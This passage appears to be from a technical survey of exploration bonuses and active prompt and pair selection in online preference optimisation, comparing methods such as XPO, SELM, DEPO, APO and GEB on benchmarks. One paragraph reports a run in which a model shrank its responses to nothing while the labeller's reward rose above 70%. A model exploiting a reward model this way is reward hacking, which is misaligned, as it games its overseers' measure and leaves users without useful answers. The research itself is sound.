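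Each bonus depends on how a response's features differ from the average features of a fixed baseline model's responses, which avoids the difficulty with absolute reward levels in COPO's formula. The theorem's guarantee does not depend on how well the initial dataset covers good responses. However, the theorem gives every prompt–response pair its own feature, and the error grows with the number of pairs. Even two-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000 would give 2.5 billion features per prompt, so the theorem suits short lists of options rather than free text.

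### A separate model for exploring

An exploration bonus usually changes the same model that people will eventually use. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) instead explores with a separate model. Its method, PbPO, trains an "enhancer" model whose responses differ from the previous main model's in ways that are poorly covered according to V. Raters compare one response from each model. PbPO then chooses the new main model cautiously, picking the one that improves most on the previous model under the least favourable reward function that still fits the labels.

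The regret bound over K rounds is proportional to κd√K, where κ is the largest inverse slope of the sigmoid, about 150 for reward gaps of up to 5. Regret here measures only the main model's shortfall, so bad responses from the enhancer don't add to it, though they still use labels.

The enhancer may still waste many labels because, unlike an optimistic learner, it ignores reward. It would keep testing answers in verse even if they could not be better than plain paragraphs. Gibberish may also have unusual features, and the enhancer's objective doesn't exclude it.

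In Jia's experiments, PbPO ran for 300 rounds, with GPT-4 labeling 32 pairs in each, for 9,600 labels in total. Removing the enhancer, which searches for novel responses, lowered the final accuracy. Replacing the cautious step that chooses the main model with ordinary reward fitting lowered it considerably more.

### Ensembles that disagree

Disagreement among an ensemble of reward models gives an estimate of uncertainty without a covariance matrix. Acting on a randomly chosen member approximates posterior sampling (also called Thompson sampling), which draws a plausible reward function at random and acts on it. In 2024, Vikranth Dwaracherla and colleagues found that uncertainty estimates could greatly improve the reward model learned from a given number of labels, but they kept the language model fixed.

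*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, updates both models. For each prompt, a 9-billion-parameter language model writes 16 responses. One hundred small networks on top of a shared reward model each predict the preference for every possible pair, and the labeller sees the pair on which the predictions vary most. Each small network has a fixed random part, which keeps the predictions from all agreeing where data are missing. Together, the small networks add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

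Measuring disagreement in predicted preferences rather than rewards avoids choosing comparisons whose winner is already clear. If half the networks predict a reward gap of 5 and half predict 10, their reward predictions differ, but they all give the same response a more than 99% chance of being preferred. If half predict a gap of −1 and half predict +1, the predicted preferences are 27% and 73%, and a label is much more informative.

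With simulated labels, this method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Part of that gain comes from online training, since the same group's online method with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than offline RLHF. The method does not use DPO, and Asghari and colleagues could not get competitive results without a separate reward model. The method also adds no exploration bonus to the language model's training, so it can only choose among responses that the model already writes.

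### Where the features mislead

All these methods depend on whether the features reflect what matters to raters. They can help with paraphrases. A reworded version of a common answer may be very improbable as an exact text, so a bonus based on its likelihood can treat it as new. In a sentiment question from Asghari and colleagues, the ensemble ranked "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." as the least informative pair, and "positive" and "Neutral." as the most informative.

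Other superficial changes move the features further. A French translation of a familiar answer will probably have quite different hidden states, and COPO's longer answers may be another example. This kind of novelty shrinks as raters compare more similar pairs. With λ = 1 and differences of length 1, reducing u to 0.1 takes 99 comparisons in each direction. Covering 512 directions, most of which may have nothing to do with reward, takes about 51,000 comparisons, which is close to the total number of labels in many published experiments.

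DEPO can also miss a new idea that takes up only a few tokens. Suppose an 800-token proof is correct only because of one 20-token step. DEPO averages hidden states over all tokens, so if only that step's hidden states change, the bonus is 40 times smaller than if every token's had changed equally. Later tokens also respond to the step, so the real bonus may be larger, but nothing guarantees that it will be large enough. This is a serious weakness, because hard proofs are the main case in which ordinary sampling fails. A likelihood-based bonus could still reward the step for being rare.

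Features can also change as the model trains. In the two-feature example, u was 0.5 for format and 0.1 for the concrete example. If training swapped the two features' meanings while V stayed the same, the learner would treat the uncertain feature as well known and the well-known one as uncertain. Recomputing V with the new features requires running every stored response through the new model. DEPO avoids this by taking its features from the frozen initial model, but then it can't detect distinctions that only the trained model represents.

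### Cost and assumptions

| Method | Main extra computation | Main assumption about novelty |
|---|---|---|
| VPO, SELM, XPO | Almost none, since training can reuse collected responses | The responses the term pushes down are the familiar ones |
| COPO | A network with about 132,000 weights | Similar hidden states mean similar responses |
| DEPO | One pass through a frozen model per response, and a 512-by-512 matrix | The reward is a weighted sum of the features |
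| O-PD-DPO, in theory | A matrix with a row for every prompt–response pair | The list of possible responses is short |
| PbPO | Training a second language model and a reward model | Poorly covered features are worth testing whatever their reward |
| Asghari and colleagues | 16 responses per prompt and 100 small networks | Disagreement between the networks reflects real uncertainty |

COPO and DEPO add only modest computation, because a language model processes a finished response much faster than it generates one. Their main disadvantage compared with likelihood-based bonuses is that they need features that separate good responses from bad ones before the labels have shown which are which.

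## Encouraging new responses compared with choosing prompts

Researchers also use uncertainty estimates like those in COPO and DEPO to decide which prompts are worth labelling. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) cites ten papers on this problem, the earliest from 2023. Both these papers and many papers on exploration bonuses call their methods "active", but the two kinds of method change different parts of the training loop.

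A response-side method takes the prompts as given and changes what the model writes, usually by adding an exploration bonus to the loss. A prompt-side method doesn't directly change how the model responds, but chooses which prompts, or which finished pairs of responses, get a label. The two can be told apart by holding the collected labels fixed. A bonus still changes how likely the model is to write a given response to a given prompt, while a selection rule affects the model only through the labels it leads to.

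| | Response-side methods | Prompt-side methods |
|---|---|---|
| What they choose | How likely the model is to write each response | Which prompts or finished pairs get a label |
| When they choose | During training, before the next responses exist | Before or after the model writes, depending on the method |
| What they try to save | Labels | Labels, generation or training time, depending on the method |
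| What they cannot fix | Labels spent on prompts with nothing left to learn | Good responses that the model never writes |

Finding unusual responses is also harder than finding unusual prompts. A pool of prompts is finite, so a program can score every prompt and pick out even a very rare one. Nobody can list all possible responses to a prompt, and a selection rule can only choose from responses that a model has already written.

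### Prompts with uncertain value: AE-Borda-DPO

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, look for prompts where the value of the best answer is uncertain. They score each response by its chance of beating a randomly drawn one, known as its Borda score, and keep a confidence interval for that score. The learner labels the prompt with the largest value of

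(highest upper end of any response) − (highest lower end of any response)

Suppose that on one prompt a paragraph has a Borda score between 0.70 and 0.80, and a dialogue between 0.10 and 0.60. The difference is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. On another prompt, two answers have intervals of 0.45 to 0.75 and 0.40 to 0.70, so the difference is 0.30. The rule picks the second prompt, even though the dialogue has the widest interval. The dialogue can't be the best answer, so learning more about its score would not change what the model should write.

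In theory, the shortfall on the worst prompt shrinks as 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, if the rewards and Borda scores are smooth enough. The language-model version, AE-Borda-DPO, works in batches:

1. Draw many more prompts than the batch needs.
2. For each prompt, sample several responses from the current model and several from the supervised fine-tuned model.
3. Estimate the intervals by running the model repeatedly with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and keep the prompts with the largest differences.
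4. For each of these prompts, send the labeller the current model's most promising response, judged by the upper end of its interval, and a random response from the fine-tuned model.

Step 4 chooses responses optimistically as well as selecting prompts, so the method is a borderline case. But it only chooses among responses that ordinary sampling has already produced. It also generates responses for every prompt it later discards, so it needs more generation in order to use fewer labels.

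Mehta and colleagues tested it on GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4o-mini as the labeller. It generally beat uniform sampling late in training, but they describe the results as somewhat noisy, with high standard errors and few repeated runs.

Their quiz-show experiment shows a limit of prompt selection. The labeller preferred a correct answer to an empty one and an empty one to a wrong one, so a model should learn to abstain when it doesn't know. Models trained on online data rarely abstained under either method, although AE-Borda-DPO did somewhat better, and models trained on ready-made pairs abstained more. Mehta and colleagues explain that they could not put the preference for abstaining into the data when the model wrote the responses itself. The model seldom wrote empty answers, and choosing different questions did not supply them.

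### When uniform sampling misses a prompt

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, prove that choosing prompts uniformly at random can fail. Their example has N prompts, far fewer than N labels, and two possible responses to each prompt. The reward is a weighted sum of two features. The better response differs from the worse one by

(1, 0) on N − 1 ordinary prompts, and (−1/2, √3/2) on one odd prompt

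The true weights are α·(1/2, √3/2), so the better response scores α/2 higher on every prompt. If uniform sampling misses the odd prompt and every label favours the better response, the best fit puts all the weight on the first feature. On the odd prompt, the worse response has the higher value of that feature, so the learner picks it.

Das and colleagues set α/2 to log(N − 1), which makes nearly every label correct. With T labels, the probability of the failure is then at least 1 − 2T/N. For 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, this lower bound is 98%, and the learner loses 9.2 in reward on the odd prompt.

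This loss is large only because the theorem measures performance on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is less than 0.001. The theorem therefore shows that uniform sampling can collect too little data on a rare kind of prompt, which matters if a mistake there is dangerous. It does not show that uniform sampling harms typical performance. It also has little relevance to a kind of prompt that makes up 1% of the pool, since 20,000 uniform draws would include about 200 of them.

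To fix this, they propose active preference optimisation (APO), which chooses the prompt and response pair with the largest uncertainty u for labelling. APO computes u from past feature differences, much as DEPO does. In the example with λ = 1, after one label on an ordinary prompt, u is 0.71 for ordinary prompts and 0.94 for the odd one. APO therefore chooses the odd prompt for the second label. If both labels are correct, the best fit recovers the true weights exactly.

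The theoretical version of APO weights each past comparison by the sigmoid's slope, so lopsided comparisons reduce the uncertainty less. The practical version drops this weighting to save computation and selects from ready-made pairs. With GPT-2 and film reviews, a reward model trained on 5% of the pairs, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. After reinforcement learning, the model that used 10% of the pairs beat the one that used a random 40% by about 60 to 40.

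A second test, with Gemma-2B and dialogue data, gave the same 60:40 result for equal numbers of labels. However, Das and colleagues built that training set to contain extra close comparisons, and they say random selection is more likely to do badly on such data. Neither test used DPO.

### Saving generation: OPTune

Generating responses can take more time than labelling them. In *OPTune*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind SE-POPO, timed online DPO with a reward model as the labeller. Generation took 71.8% of the time, training 28.1% and scoring 0.1%.

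OPTune ranks prompts by the reward of their current responses. Each round, it generates new responses only for the lowest-ranked share and reuses the old ones for the rest. It also weights each pair's DPO loss by σ(β₂ × reward gap), so pairs with a clear winner count for more. Generating for half the prompts made a round 1.56 times as fast, and generating for 70% made it 1.27 times as fast. Selecting the same share of prompts at random would save as much generation, so OPTune is better than random selection only if it produces better models.

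| | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| New responses for all prompts | 15.43% | 56.82 |
| Random 50% | 15.28% | 57.31 |
| OPTune 50% | 15.63% | 56.91 |
| Random 70% | 15.39% | 57.27 |
| OPTune 70% | 16.45% | 57.65 |

At 50%, the two methods perform almost equally, though random selection is ahead on the benchmarks. At 70%, OPTune is slightly better on both. In a small human study, raters preferred OPTune's responses 24% of the time and random selection's 15% of the time.

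Chen and colleagues motivate the rule by showing that the lower-ranked half of the prompts produced 68.6% of the reward gain in the next round. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, because a prompt whose sampled responses happened to be poor will tend to get better ones next time, even if the model has not changed.

Ranking prompts by reward can also be misleading, because comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. A reward model trained on them may therefore score every answer to one prompt lower than every answer to another for no meaningful reason. Even when a prompt's responses really are poor, OPTune draws new ones from the same model, which will usually fail again to produce a very rare good answer.

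### ActiveDPO: new responses without an incentive for novelty

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) both generates new responses and selects which pairs to label. Each round, the latest model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 possible pairs. ActiveDPO sends 50 of these pairs to the labeller, then trains the model on them.

ActiveDPO's selection rule also uses u, but its features come from the model being trained. For each pair, ActiveDPO computes the gradient of each response's implicit reward with respect to the model's weights, and takes the difference between the two gradients. It computes gradients only for a small set of added weights and compresses the result to 8,192 numbers. It also scales each gradient to length one, because shorter responses otherwise tend to have larger gradients. After each choice it updates the matrix, so the next pair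 differs from those already in the batch.

ActiveDPO generates new responses every round, as ordinary online DPO does. Nothing in its loss makes the model write differently, so it is a prompt-side method by the test above. It can still help with rare responses that the model happens to generate. If 1 response in 518 is a dialogue, a round's 3,000 responses contain about six dialogues, whereas 50 randomly chosen pairs contain 0.2 on average. A rule that favours unfamiliar pairs could send most of the six to the labeller, and if the labeller prefers them, the next model will write more dialogues.

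In tests on summarisation and long-form question answering with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B, ActiveDPO generally got higher rewards than random selection, APO and an earlier rule based on the model's own reward estimates. The same reward model supplied the labels and the final scores, and the version of APO tested did not regenerate its responses, so ActiveDPO's lead over APO may not come from selection alone. Lin and colleagues note that selection methods tend to perform more similarly on larger models.

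### Ten prompts and forty labels

A made-up example shows where each approach helps. Suppose there are ten unrelated prompts, so a label on one says nothing about the others:

- On prompts 1–3, the model always gives the same ordinary answer. A much better one exists, with a reward 2 higher, but ordinary sampling never produces it.
- On prompts 4–7, the model writes two kinds of answer equally often. One has a reward 1 higher than the other, and the learner doesn't know which.
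- On prompts 8–10, the model already gives the best answer.

After 40 labels, the model answers each prompt with whichever kind of answer won more comparisons on it, with ties broken at random. Uniform labelling gives each prompt four labels. On prompts 4–7, half of the random pairs contain two answers of the same kind, so the model identifies the better kind only 74% of the time. A selection rule can raise this to 93% by using all 40 labels on these four prompts and labelling only pairs containing both kinds of answer.

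Suppose the response-side method uses a bonus that makes the model write the missing answer on prompts 1–3 and changes nothing on the other prompts. Raters then compare that answer with the ordinary one. The combined method uses 12 labels on prompts 1–3 and 28 on prompts 4–7.

| Method | Total shortfall in reward, prompts 1–3 | Total shortfall in reward, prompts 4–7 |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 6.0 | 2.0 |
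| Ordinary sampling, uniform labelling | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary sampling, selected pairs | 6.0 | 0.3 |
| New responses, uniform labelling | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| New responses, selected pairs | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The size of the bonus's advantage depends on the assumptions. Without prompts like the first three, the bonus would have no advantage, and a real bonus might also waste labels on odd answers to the other seven.

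The example also shows that selecting prompts can make the problem worse. The sampled responses are nearly identical on prompts 1–3 and 8–10, so a rule based on their differences stops labelling both groups. If a practitioner selects prompts first and explores only on those, the model still won't produce the missing answers. A combined method should therefore explore before it selects. It could train with a bonus, sample several responses to every prompt, and then label the pairs whose outcome is least certain. OPTune's ranking might help decide where to explore if reward scores are comparable across prompts.

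*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) collects responses to each prompt from many language models, then selects informative pairs to label. This partly serves the goal of getting novel responses, because other models can supply answers that the model in training would rarely write. Its datasets produced better models than datasets built with fixed selection heuristics. The paper leaves prompt selection for future work.

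### A negative result for selection

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection with one active rule in online DPO. The rule first picks the prompts on which the model's responses have the highest entropy, then the response pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. The models were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The labellers were a weak reward model based on DeBERTa, the stronger Skywork model, the safety-focused Beaver model and three versions of GPT-5. Each run used 10,000 examples on harmlessness, helpfulness or general instructions.

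Random selection had a higher average win rate against the starting model than the active rule did in 17 of their 27 comparisons, and a lower one in the other 10. It won all six comparisons with a GPT-5 model as the judge. When the full GPT-5 judged Qwen2.5-7B, random selection had a win rate of 54.7% and the active rule had 49.0%, no better than the starting model. One cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds with random selection.

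The active rule sometimes prevented a collapse in general ability. On harmlessness with Gemma-2B and the DeBERTa labeller, average benchmark accuracy fell by 12.4 points with random selection and 0.4 with the active rule. Oh and colleagues suggest that the rule may help stabilise fragile runs. But this protection is unreliable, because on general instructions with Llama-3.2-3B and the same labeller, accuracy fell by 9.4 points with the active rule and rose by 1.1 with random selection.

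They acknowledge testing only one selection strategy, no model larger than 7 billion parameters, and no code or long reasoning tasks. The first limit matters most here because their strategy favours large gaps in implicit reward. A large gap means the model already strongly prefers one response, and if the label agrees, DPO learns little from the pair. Lin and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier rule that also favours large gaps, and in their comparison it did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. Both results count against rules of this kind, but not necessarily against rules that measure uncertainty differently.

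### Positive results for selection

In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) select prompts on which the model's responses differ clearly in quality. They sample five responses per prompt, use a reward model to predict the outcome of every pairing, and compute the variance of these predictions. The variance is zero if all the responses are equally good, and it cannot exceed 0.25.

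Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the half of a chat dataset's prompts with the highest variance gave a length-controlled win rate of 36.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 33.6% for a random half and 32.9% for the lowest half. On another dataset, the figures were 36.2%, 34.9% and 34.8%. In a further test using the dataset's original labels, training on the top tenth of the prompts gave 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. That test didn't include a random tenth, so shorter training may explain part of the gain.

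Their theoretical argument is weaker than these results. Their first theorem bounds the size of the DPO gradient by the variance of the model's own predicted preferences. All implicit rewards are zero at the start of training, which makes this variance zero too. The theorem as printed would therefore imply that the first gradient is zero and DPO can never start learning. The practical method avoids this by using an external reward model. Guo and colleagues also used fixed datasets rather than a repeated online loop.

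The strongest positive result for online training comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, published in 2026 in the proceedings of VLDB, a database conference. Their method, DOTA, selects prompts before the model writes anything, so it saves generation as well as training:

1. Generate pairs for a random 3% of the prompts, and use them to train an embedding model that places prompts close together if they are likely to produce similar pairs.
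2. Group all the prompts into clusters.
3. Choose a cluster, sample some prompts from it, generate responses and have a reward model pick the winner of each pair.
4. Score the cluster by the average of log π(rejected) − log π(chosen), and add a bonus that shrinks as the cluster's prompts are sampled more often. The next prompts come from the cluster with the highest total.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the round has responses to 30% of the prompts. The model then trains on them and the next round begins. The table shows the average score on nine benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding after three rounds.

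| Model | Random 30% | DOTA 30% | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 39.25 | 42.79 | 42.43 |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.44 | 52.60 | 52.90 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.89 | 45.57 | 45.79 |

DOTA used about as much computation as random selection and less than a third as much as training on all prompts. Its models are similar in size to those of Oh and colleagues, so model size alone can't explain the opposite results. A more likely reason is that DOTA uses labels to find prompts where the model favours the worse response, whereas the rule that Oh and colleagues tested uses only the model's probabilities. Also, one study measured benchmark accuracy, while the other mainly measured win rates.

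DOTA is the closest of these methods to a search for novelty because its score is high when an unlikely response has beaten a likely one. It generates responses to prompts where this has happened before, but still relies on ordinary sampling to produce the unlikely response. The score also depends on length because it uses the total log-probability of each response. If every token has a probability of one half, a chosen response 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 69 to the score, whatever the model has learned. Zhang and colleagues defend totals as a measure of the whole response, but the score may be higher for some prompts partly because the longer answer won.

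### What the negative result means for exploration bonuses

Oh and colleagues used the same ordinary sampling to generate responses in both arms of their experiment, with no exploration bonus. Their experiment therefore does not test response-side methods. In the ten-prompt example, their result is evidence about prompts 4–7 but not about prompts 1–3.

They suggest that modern models start from such strong pretraining that ordinary samples already contain enough useful variety. If so, a bonus for novel responses would add little on everyday chat prompts. But the experiment compared only ways of choosing among sampled responses, so it can't show whether better responses were missing from the samples.

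In one of their failed runs, which used Gemma-2B with the Beaver reward model as the labeller, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero while the win rate according to that reward model rose above 70%. Ordinary sampling was enough to find this flaw in the labeller. A method that pushes the model towards unusual text could find such flaws sooner, so tests of exploration bonuses need a quality measure independent of the labeller.

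## What the experiments show

Most of the groups measure quality independently of the labeller with AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 is the judge. The table shows length-controlled win rates after the last round for online DPO with and without a bonus.

| Method | Base model | Labeller | Rounds | DPO | With bonus | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELM | Zephyr-7B-SFT | PairRM (0.4B) | 3, after one of plain DPO | 22.19% | 24.25% | +2.06 |
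| VPO | Zephyr-7B-SFT | PairRM (0.4B) | 3, after one of plain DPO | 22.19% | 22.15% | −0.04 |
| SELM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM (0.4B) | 3 | 33.17% | 34.67% | +1.50 |
| XPO | Llama-3-8B-SFT | An 8B preference model | 3 | 27.33% | 29.35% | +2.02 |
| XPO, in the SE-POPO tests | Llama-3-8B-SFT | GRM (8B) | 3 | 36.10% | 38.23% | +2.13 |
| SE-POPO | Llama-3-8B-SFT | GRM (8B) | 3 | 36.10% | 40.12% | +4.02 |
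| GEB, bonus −π | Llama-3-8B-SFT | URM (8B) | 3 | 25.72% | 28.27% | +2.55 |
| GEB, bonus 1/π | Llama-3-8B-SFT | URM (8B) | 3 | 25.72% | 26.10% | +0.38 |
| GEB, bonus arctanh(1 − π) | Llama-3-8B-SFT | URM (8B) | 3 | 25.72% | 24.90% | −0.82 |

Seven of the nine rows show a gain, and the average is 1.5 points. The last six rows appear to start from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, yet plain DPO scored from 25.7% to 36.1%, depending on who ran it and which labeller they used. That spread is far larger than the gain from any bonus, so only comparisons within one group's experiments mean much.

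### The 2024 results

SELM's headline gains, 16.24 points for Zephyr and 11.75 for Llama-3, are measured against the starting models. Plain iterative DPO gained 14.18 and 10.25 points in the same set-up, so the bonus accounts for about an eighth of SELM's improvement. The DPO baseline is strong because Zhang and colleagues searched over batch sizes, learning rates and numbers of rounds to find its best settings. They then reused those settings for SELM.

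SELM also scored slightly higher than DPO on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of ten. SELM scored 7.61 against DPO's 7.46 for Zephyr, and 8.25 against 8.18 for Llama-3. Its average on six academic tests was 0.5 points higher than DPO's for Zephyr and 0.2 points higher for Llama-3.

The VPO run on Zephyr used SELM's set-up, and its DPO figures come from the SELM experiments. VPO's best AlpacaEval score, 22.53%, came after the first round. By the third round, VPO was level with DPO on AlpacaEval but still ahead on MT-Bench (7.61 against 7.46).

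VPO's other early tests provide less evidence about finding rare responses. In one simulation, a learner chose among ten options with random rewards. With a well-chosen α, VPO had slightly higher regret than ordinary reward fitting over the first 100 rounds and lower regret in the long run. But the simulation had no rare option to discover, because β was 1 and the reference model chose every option at least 3.9% of the time.

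On TL;DR, a summarisation task, a small PaLM 2 model wrote the summaries and a larger one labelled them. VPO's win rate against the starting model fluctuated more than online DPO's, especially with the larger of two values of α, but ended higher. The larger α also did better in direct comparisons with online DPO. The results on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, come from the offline, pessimistic version of VPO, so they are not evidence that exploration helps.

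XPO also led by a similar margin on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts (27.2 against 24.9). On the school mathematics test GSM8K, XPO raised the starting model's score from 73.46% to 75.97%, while DPO lowered it slightly to 72.93%. Xie and colleagues also compared XPO with a model trained on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt. That model scored higher on AlpacaEval (31.7%) but lower on Arena-Hard (23.1), so the bonus did about as well as wider sampling with a quarter as many responses.

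Xie and colleagues caution, however, that training runs with different random seeds can differ by 3 to 4 points on both chat tests, which is more than their two-point gain on each.

### When the lead appears

A bonus for novel responses can improve only the data collected in later rounds, so any benefit should appear in the second round or later. The next table shows each method's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval, in percentage points.

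| Method | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELM, Zephyr | −0.01 | −0.28 | +2.06 |
| SELM, Llama-3 | +0.20 | −0.38 | +1.50 |
| XPO | −1.13 | +0.97 | +2.02 |
| VPO, Zephyr | +2.00 | −0.28 | −0.04 |

SELM and XPO roughly follow the predicted pattern. VPO does the opposite, since its entire lead appeared before new data could have contributed. (VPO's second-round win rates match SELM's to two decimal places, both with and without length control. This may be a copying error.) The first column shows that differences of one or two points can arise without novel responses.

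According to the theory, exploration reaches a given quality with fewer labels. These experiments instead fix the number of labels and compare quality, but their round-by-round scores allow a rough check of the theory. XPO scored 24.65% after two rounds, well below DPO's 27.33% after three. On Zephyr, SELM's second-round score was also below DPO's third-round score. On Llama-3 it was slightly above, but DPO's own second-round score was also higher than its third. These results give little sign that an exploration bonus reduces the labels needed by a third.

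### Later tests and re-runs

SE-POPO has the largest gain in the first table, four points over DPO and two over XPO. Its lead was much smaller when responses were scored with the reward model that supplied the training labels. On held-out prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, SE-POPO won 73.33% of comparisons, XPO 73.01% and DPO 72.37%. The SE-POPO group considers scoring with that reward model the more relevant test because, in real use, the same people would provide the labels and judge the result. SE-POPO came first on four of nine academic tests, DPO on three and XPO on two.

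Zhang, Tang and colleagues report that DEPO consistently outperforms strong baselines. But the confidence bonus has almost no influence in DEPO's loss as printed, so an improvement would not by itself show that measuring uncertainty helps.

Li and colleagues ran the most useful check, comparing SELM, XPO and VPO with their own GEB bonuses using the same prompts and labeller. The table shows how often each model, trained with the usual KL penalty, beat its starting model on held-out prompts.

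| Method | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.42% | 73.11% |
| SELM | 77.56% | 74.19% |
| XPO | 79.71% | 72.40% |
| VPO | 78.57% | 71.61% |
| GEB, bonus −π | 81.00% | 74.34% |
| GEB, bonus 1/π | 80.00% | 74.76% |
| GEB, bonus arctanh(1 − π) | 79.71% | 74.98% |

Each of the three older methods beat DPO on one model and lost to it on the other. Across the six comparisons, they averaged 0.1 points below DPO. SELM and XPO had higher average rewards than DPO on both models, but by at most 0.008, while DPO's own average reward varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between runs.

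Li and colleagues repeated the DPO and GEB runs five times. DPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 1.32 points on Mistral and 0.86 on Llama-3. If the older methods vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.9 points on Mistral and 1.2 on Llama-3, and chance could easily produce a difference as large as any of the six. The average of the six has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the re-runs are consistent with no effect, but also with a true gain of one point.

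A gain of that size is hard to detect. If the standard deviation between runs is one point, an experimenter would need about 17 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of finding a one-point difference statistically significant. Nearly all the published comparisons use far fewer runs.

The evidence for GEB is better. In the repeated runs, its three bonuses beat DPO by 2.1 to 3.1 points on Mistral and 1.0 to 1.7 on Llama-3. When two other penalties are counted along with KL, 13 of 18 comparisons were significant at the 5% level. Li and colleagues tested their own method and chose the bonus weight from five values, which favours GEB somewhat. Still, the most natural reading of these runs is that GEB produces a small real gain on chat prompts.

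They also tested the uncalibrated bonus that they criticise on theoretical grounds. As their theory predicts, it scored exactly the same as DPO under the KL penalty, and under the other two penalties it did worse in three of four comparisons. These results support their analysis of that bonus but are not evidence against SELM, XPO or VPO.

### How strong was the bonus?

If the bonus causes the gains, its strength should matter. Xie and colleagues set XPO's α to 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third. With their β of 0.1, the DPO loss initially pushed on a response 5,000 times as strongly as the bonus did. The SE-POPO group also ran XPO with β = 0.1, but set α to 0.001, 100 times Xie and colleagues' first-round value. XPO's gain over DPO was nearly the same in both cases, at 2.0 and 2.1 points.

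Two explanations seem possible. Performance may be very insensitive to α, so that even a tiny but consistent push is enough. Or much of the gain in one or both experiments may be luck. A few runs with different seeds at each value of α would help settle this.

Other reports are mixed on how sensitive results are to the size of the bonus. Zhang and colleagues found that on Zephyr, SELM with α = 0.0001 behaved much like plain DPO, while a large α made it too optimistic to be very effective. Yet SELM gained 1.5 points on Llama-3 with the same α of 0.0001. Li and colleagues suggest tuning the size of the bonus relative to the main loss. In their runs, performance was stable when this ratio was between one in a hundred and one in a million. Larger bonuses interfered with learning from the labels, and smaller ones gave the same results as DPO.

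Tuning can also create an apparent gain. DPO has no α to tune, so a method with a bonus gets several attempts while the baseline gets one. The SE-POPO paper tried five values of α for both XPO and SE-POPO and chose between them by their performance on AlpacaEval, the test that shows the largest gains. If α made no difference and runs varied with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five runs would still score about 1.2 points above average. It would be fairer to choose α on separate prompts and to pick the best of five seeds for plain DPO.

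### Did the responses become more novel?

Li and colleagues tested in two ways whether a bonus makes the model write anything new, since win rates don't measure this. Both tests used responses sampled in the last round.

The experiments first measured how likely the responses were under the reference model. All three GEB bonuses produced more low-probability responses than DPO did, so by the first meaning of novelty the bonuses worked. But the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so a longer response is usually less likely. If each token has a probability of one half, 30 extra tokens make a response a billion times less likely, even if they only repeat what came before. A shift in total probability could therefore reflect longer answers as well as new kinds of answer. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens would help separate these effects.

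The other measure was distinct-n, the share of all sequences of n words in the sampled text that are different from one another.

| Method | Single words | Pairs | Triples | Sequences of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.0189 | 0.2700 | 0.6349 | 0.8418 |
| GEB, bonus −π | 0.0192 | 0.2694 | 0.6323 | 0.8420 |
| GEB, bonus 1/π | 0.0191 | 0.2738 | 0.6401 | 0.8448 |
| GEB, bonus arctanh(1 − π) | 0.0192 | 0.2730 | 0.6391 | 0.8447 |

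The largest increase in these scores is under 2%, and the bonus −π scores below DPO on pairs and triples. Li and colleagues describe the samples as qualitatively more diverse, which seems too strong a claim for differences this small.

Distinct-n can miss changes in form, though. If a tenth of the answers changed from plain paragraphs to dialogues between a teacher and a child, the score might hardly change, because they would still use much the same words. It also pools the answers to all prompts, so it is a poor measure of how much the answers to any one prompt vary. A better test would draw many responses to the same prompt and count the different approaches.

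Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the responses' coherence from 0 (fully coherent) to 3 (complete nonsense). Under the KL penalty, responses averaged 1.24 with DPO and between 1.08 and 1.32 with the three bonuses, so the bonuses did not simply make the model write gibberish.

The effect of a bonus is clearer in a simulation with 1,000 options, where the reference model rarely chose the best one. Over 5,000 rounds of 64 samples each, DPO never found the best option and settled on a worse one, while all three versions with a GEB bonus found it. Each option had its own adjustable score, so what was learned about one option didn't carry over to others. This matches the theory's setting well but is much less like a language model.

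### Hard mathematics problems

The largest gains come from a test that Li and colleagues designed to make good responses rare. They started with about 17,000 mathematics problems and removed those that Qwen2.5-7B solved within two attempts, which left 12,000. An automatic checker marked answers as correct or wrong, and each training pair contained one of each. They then measured pass@16, the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts.

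| Method | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.80% | 57.78% | 23.23% |
| GEB, bonus −π | 92.80% | 64.59% | 28.23% |
| GEB, bonus 1/π | 93.00% | 65.78% | 29.48% |
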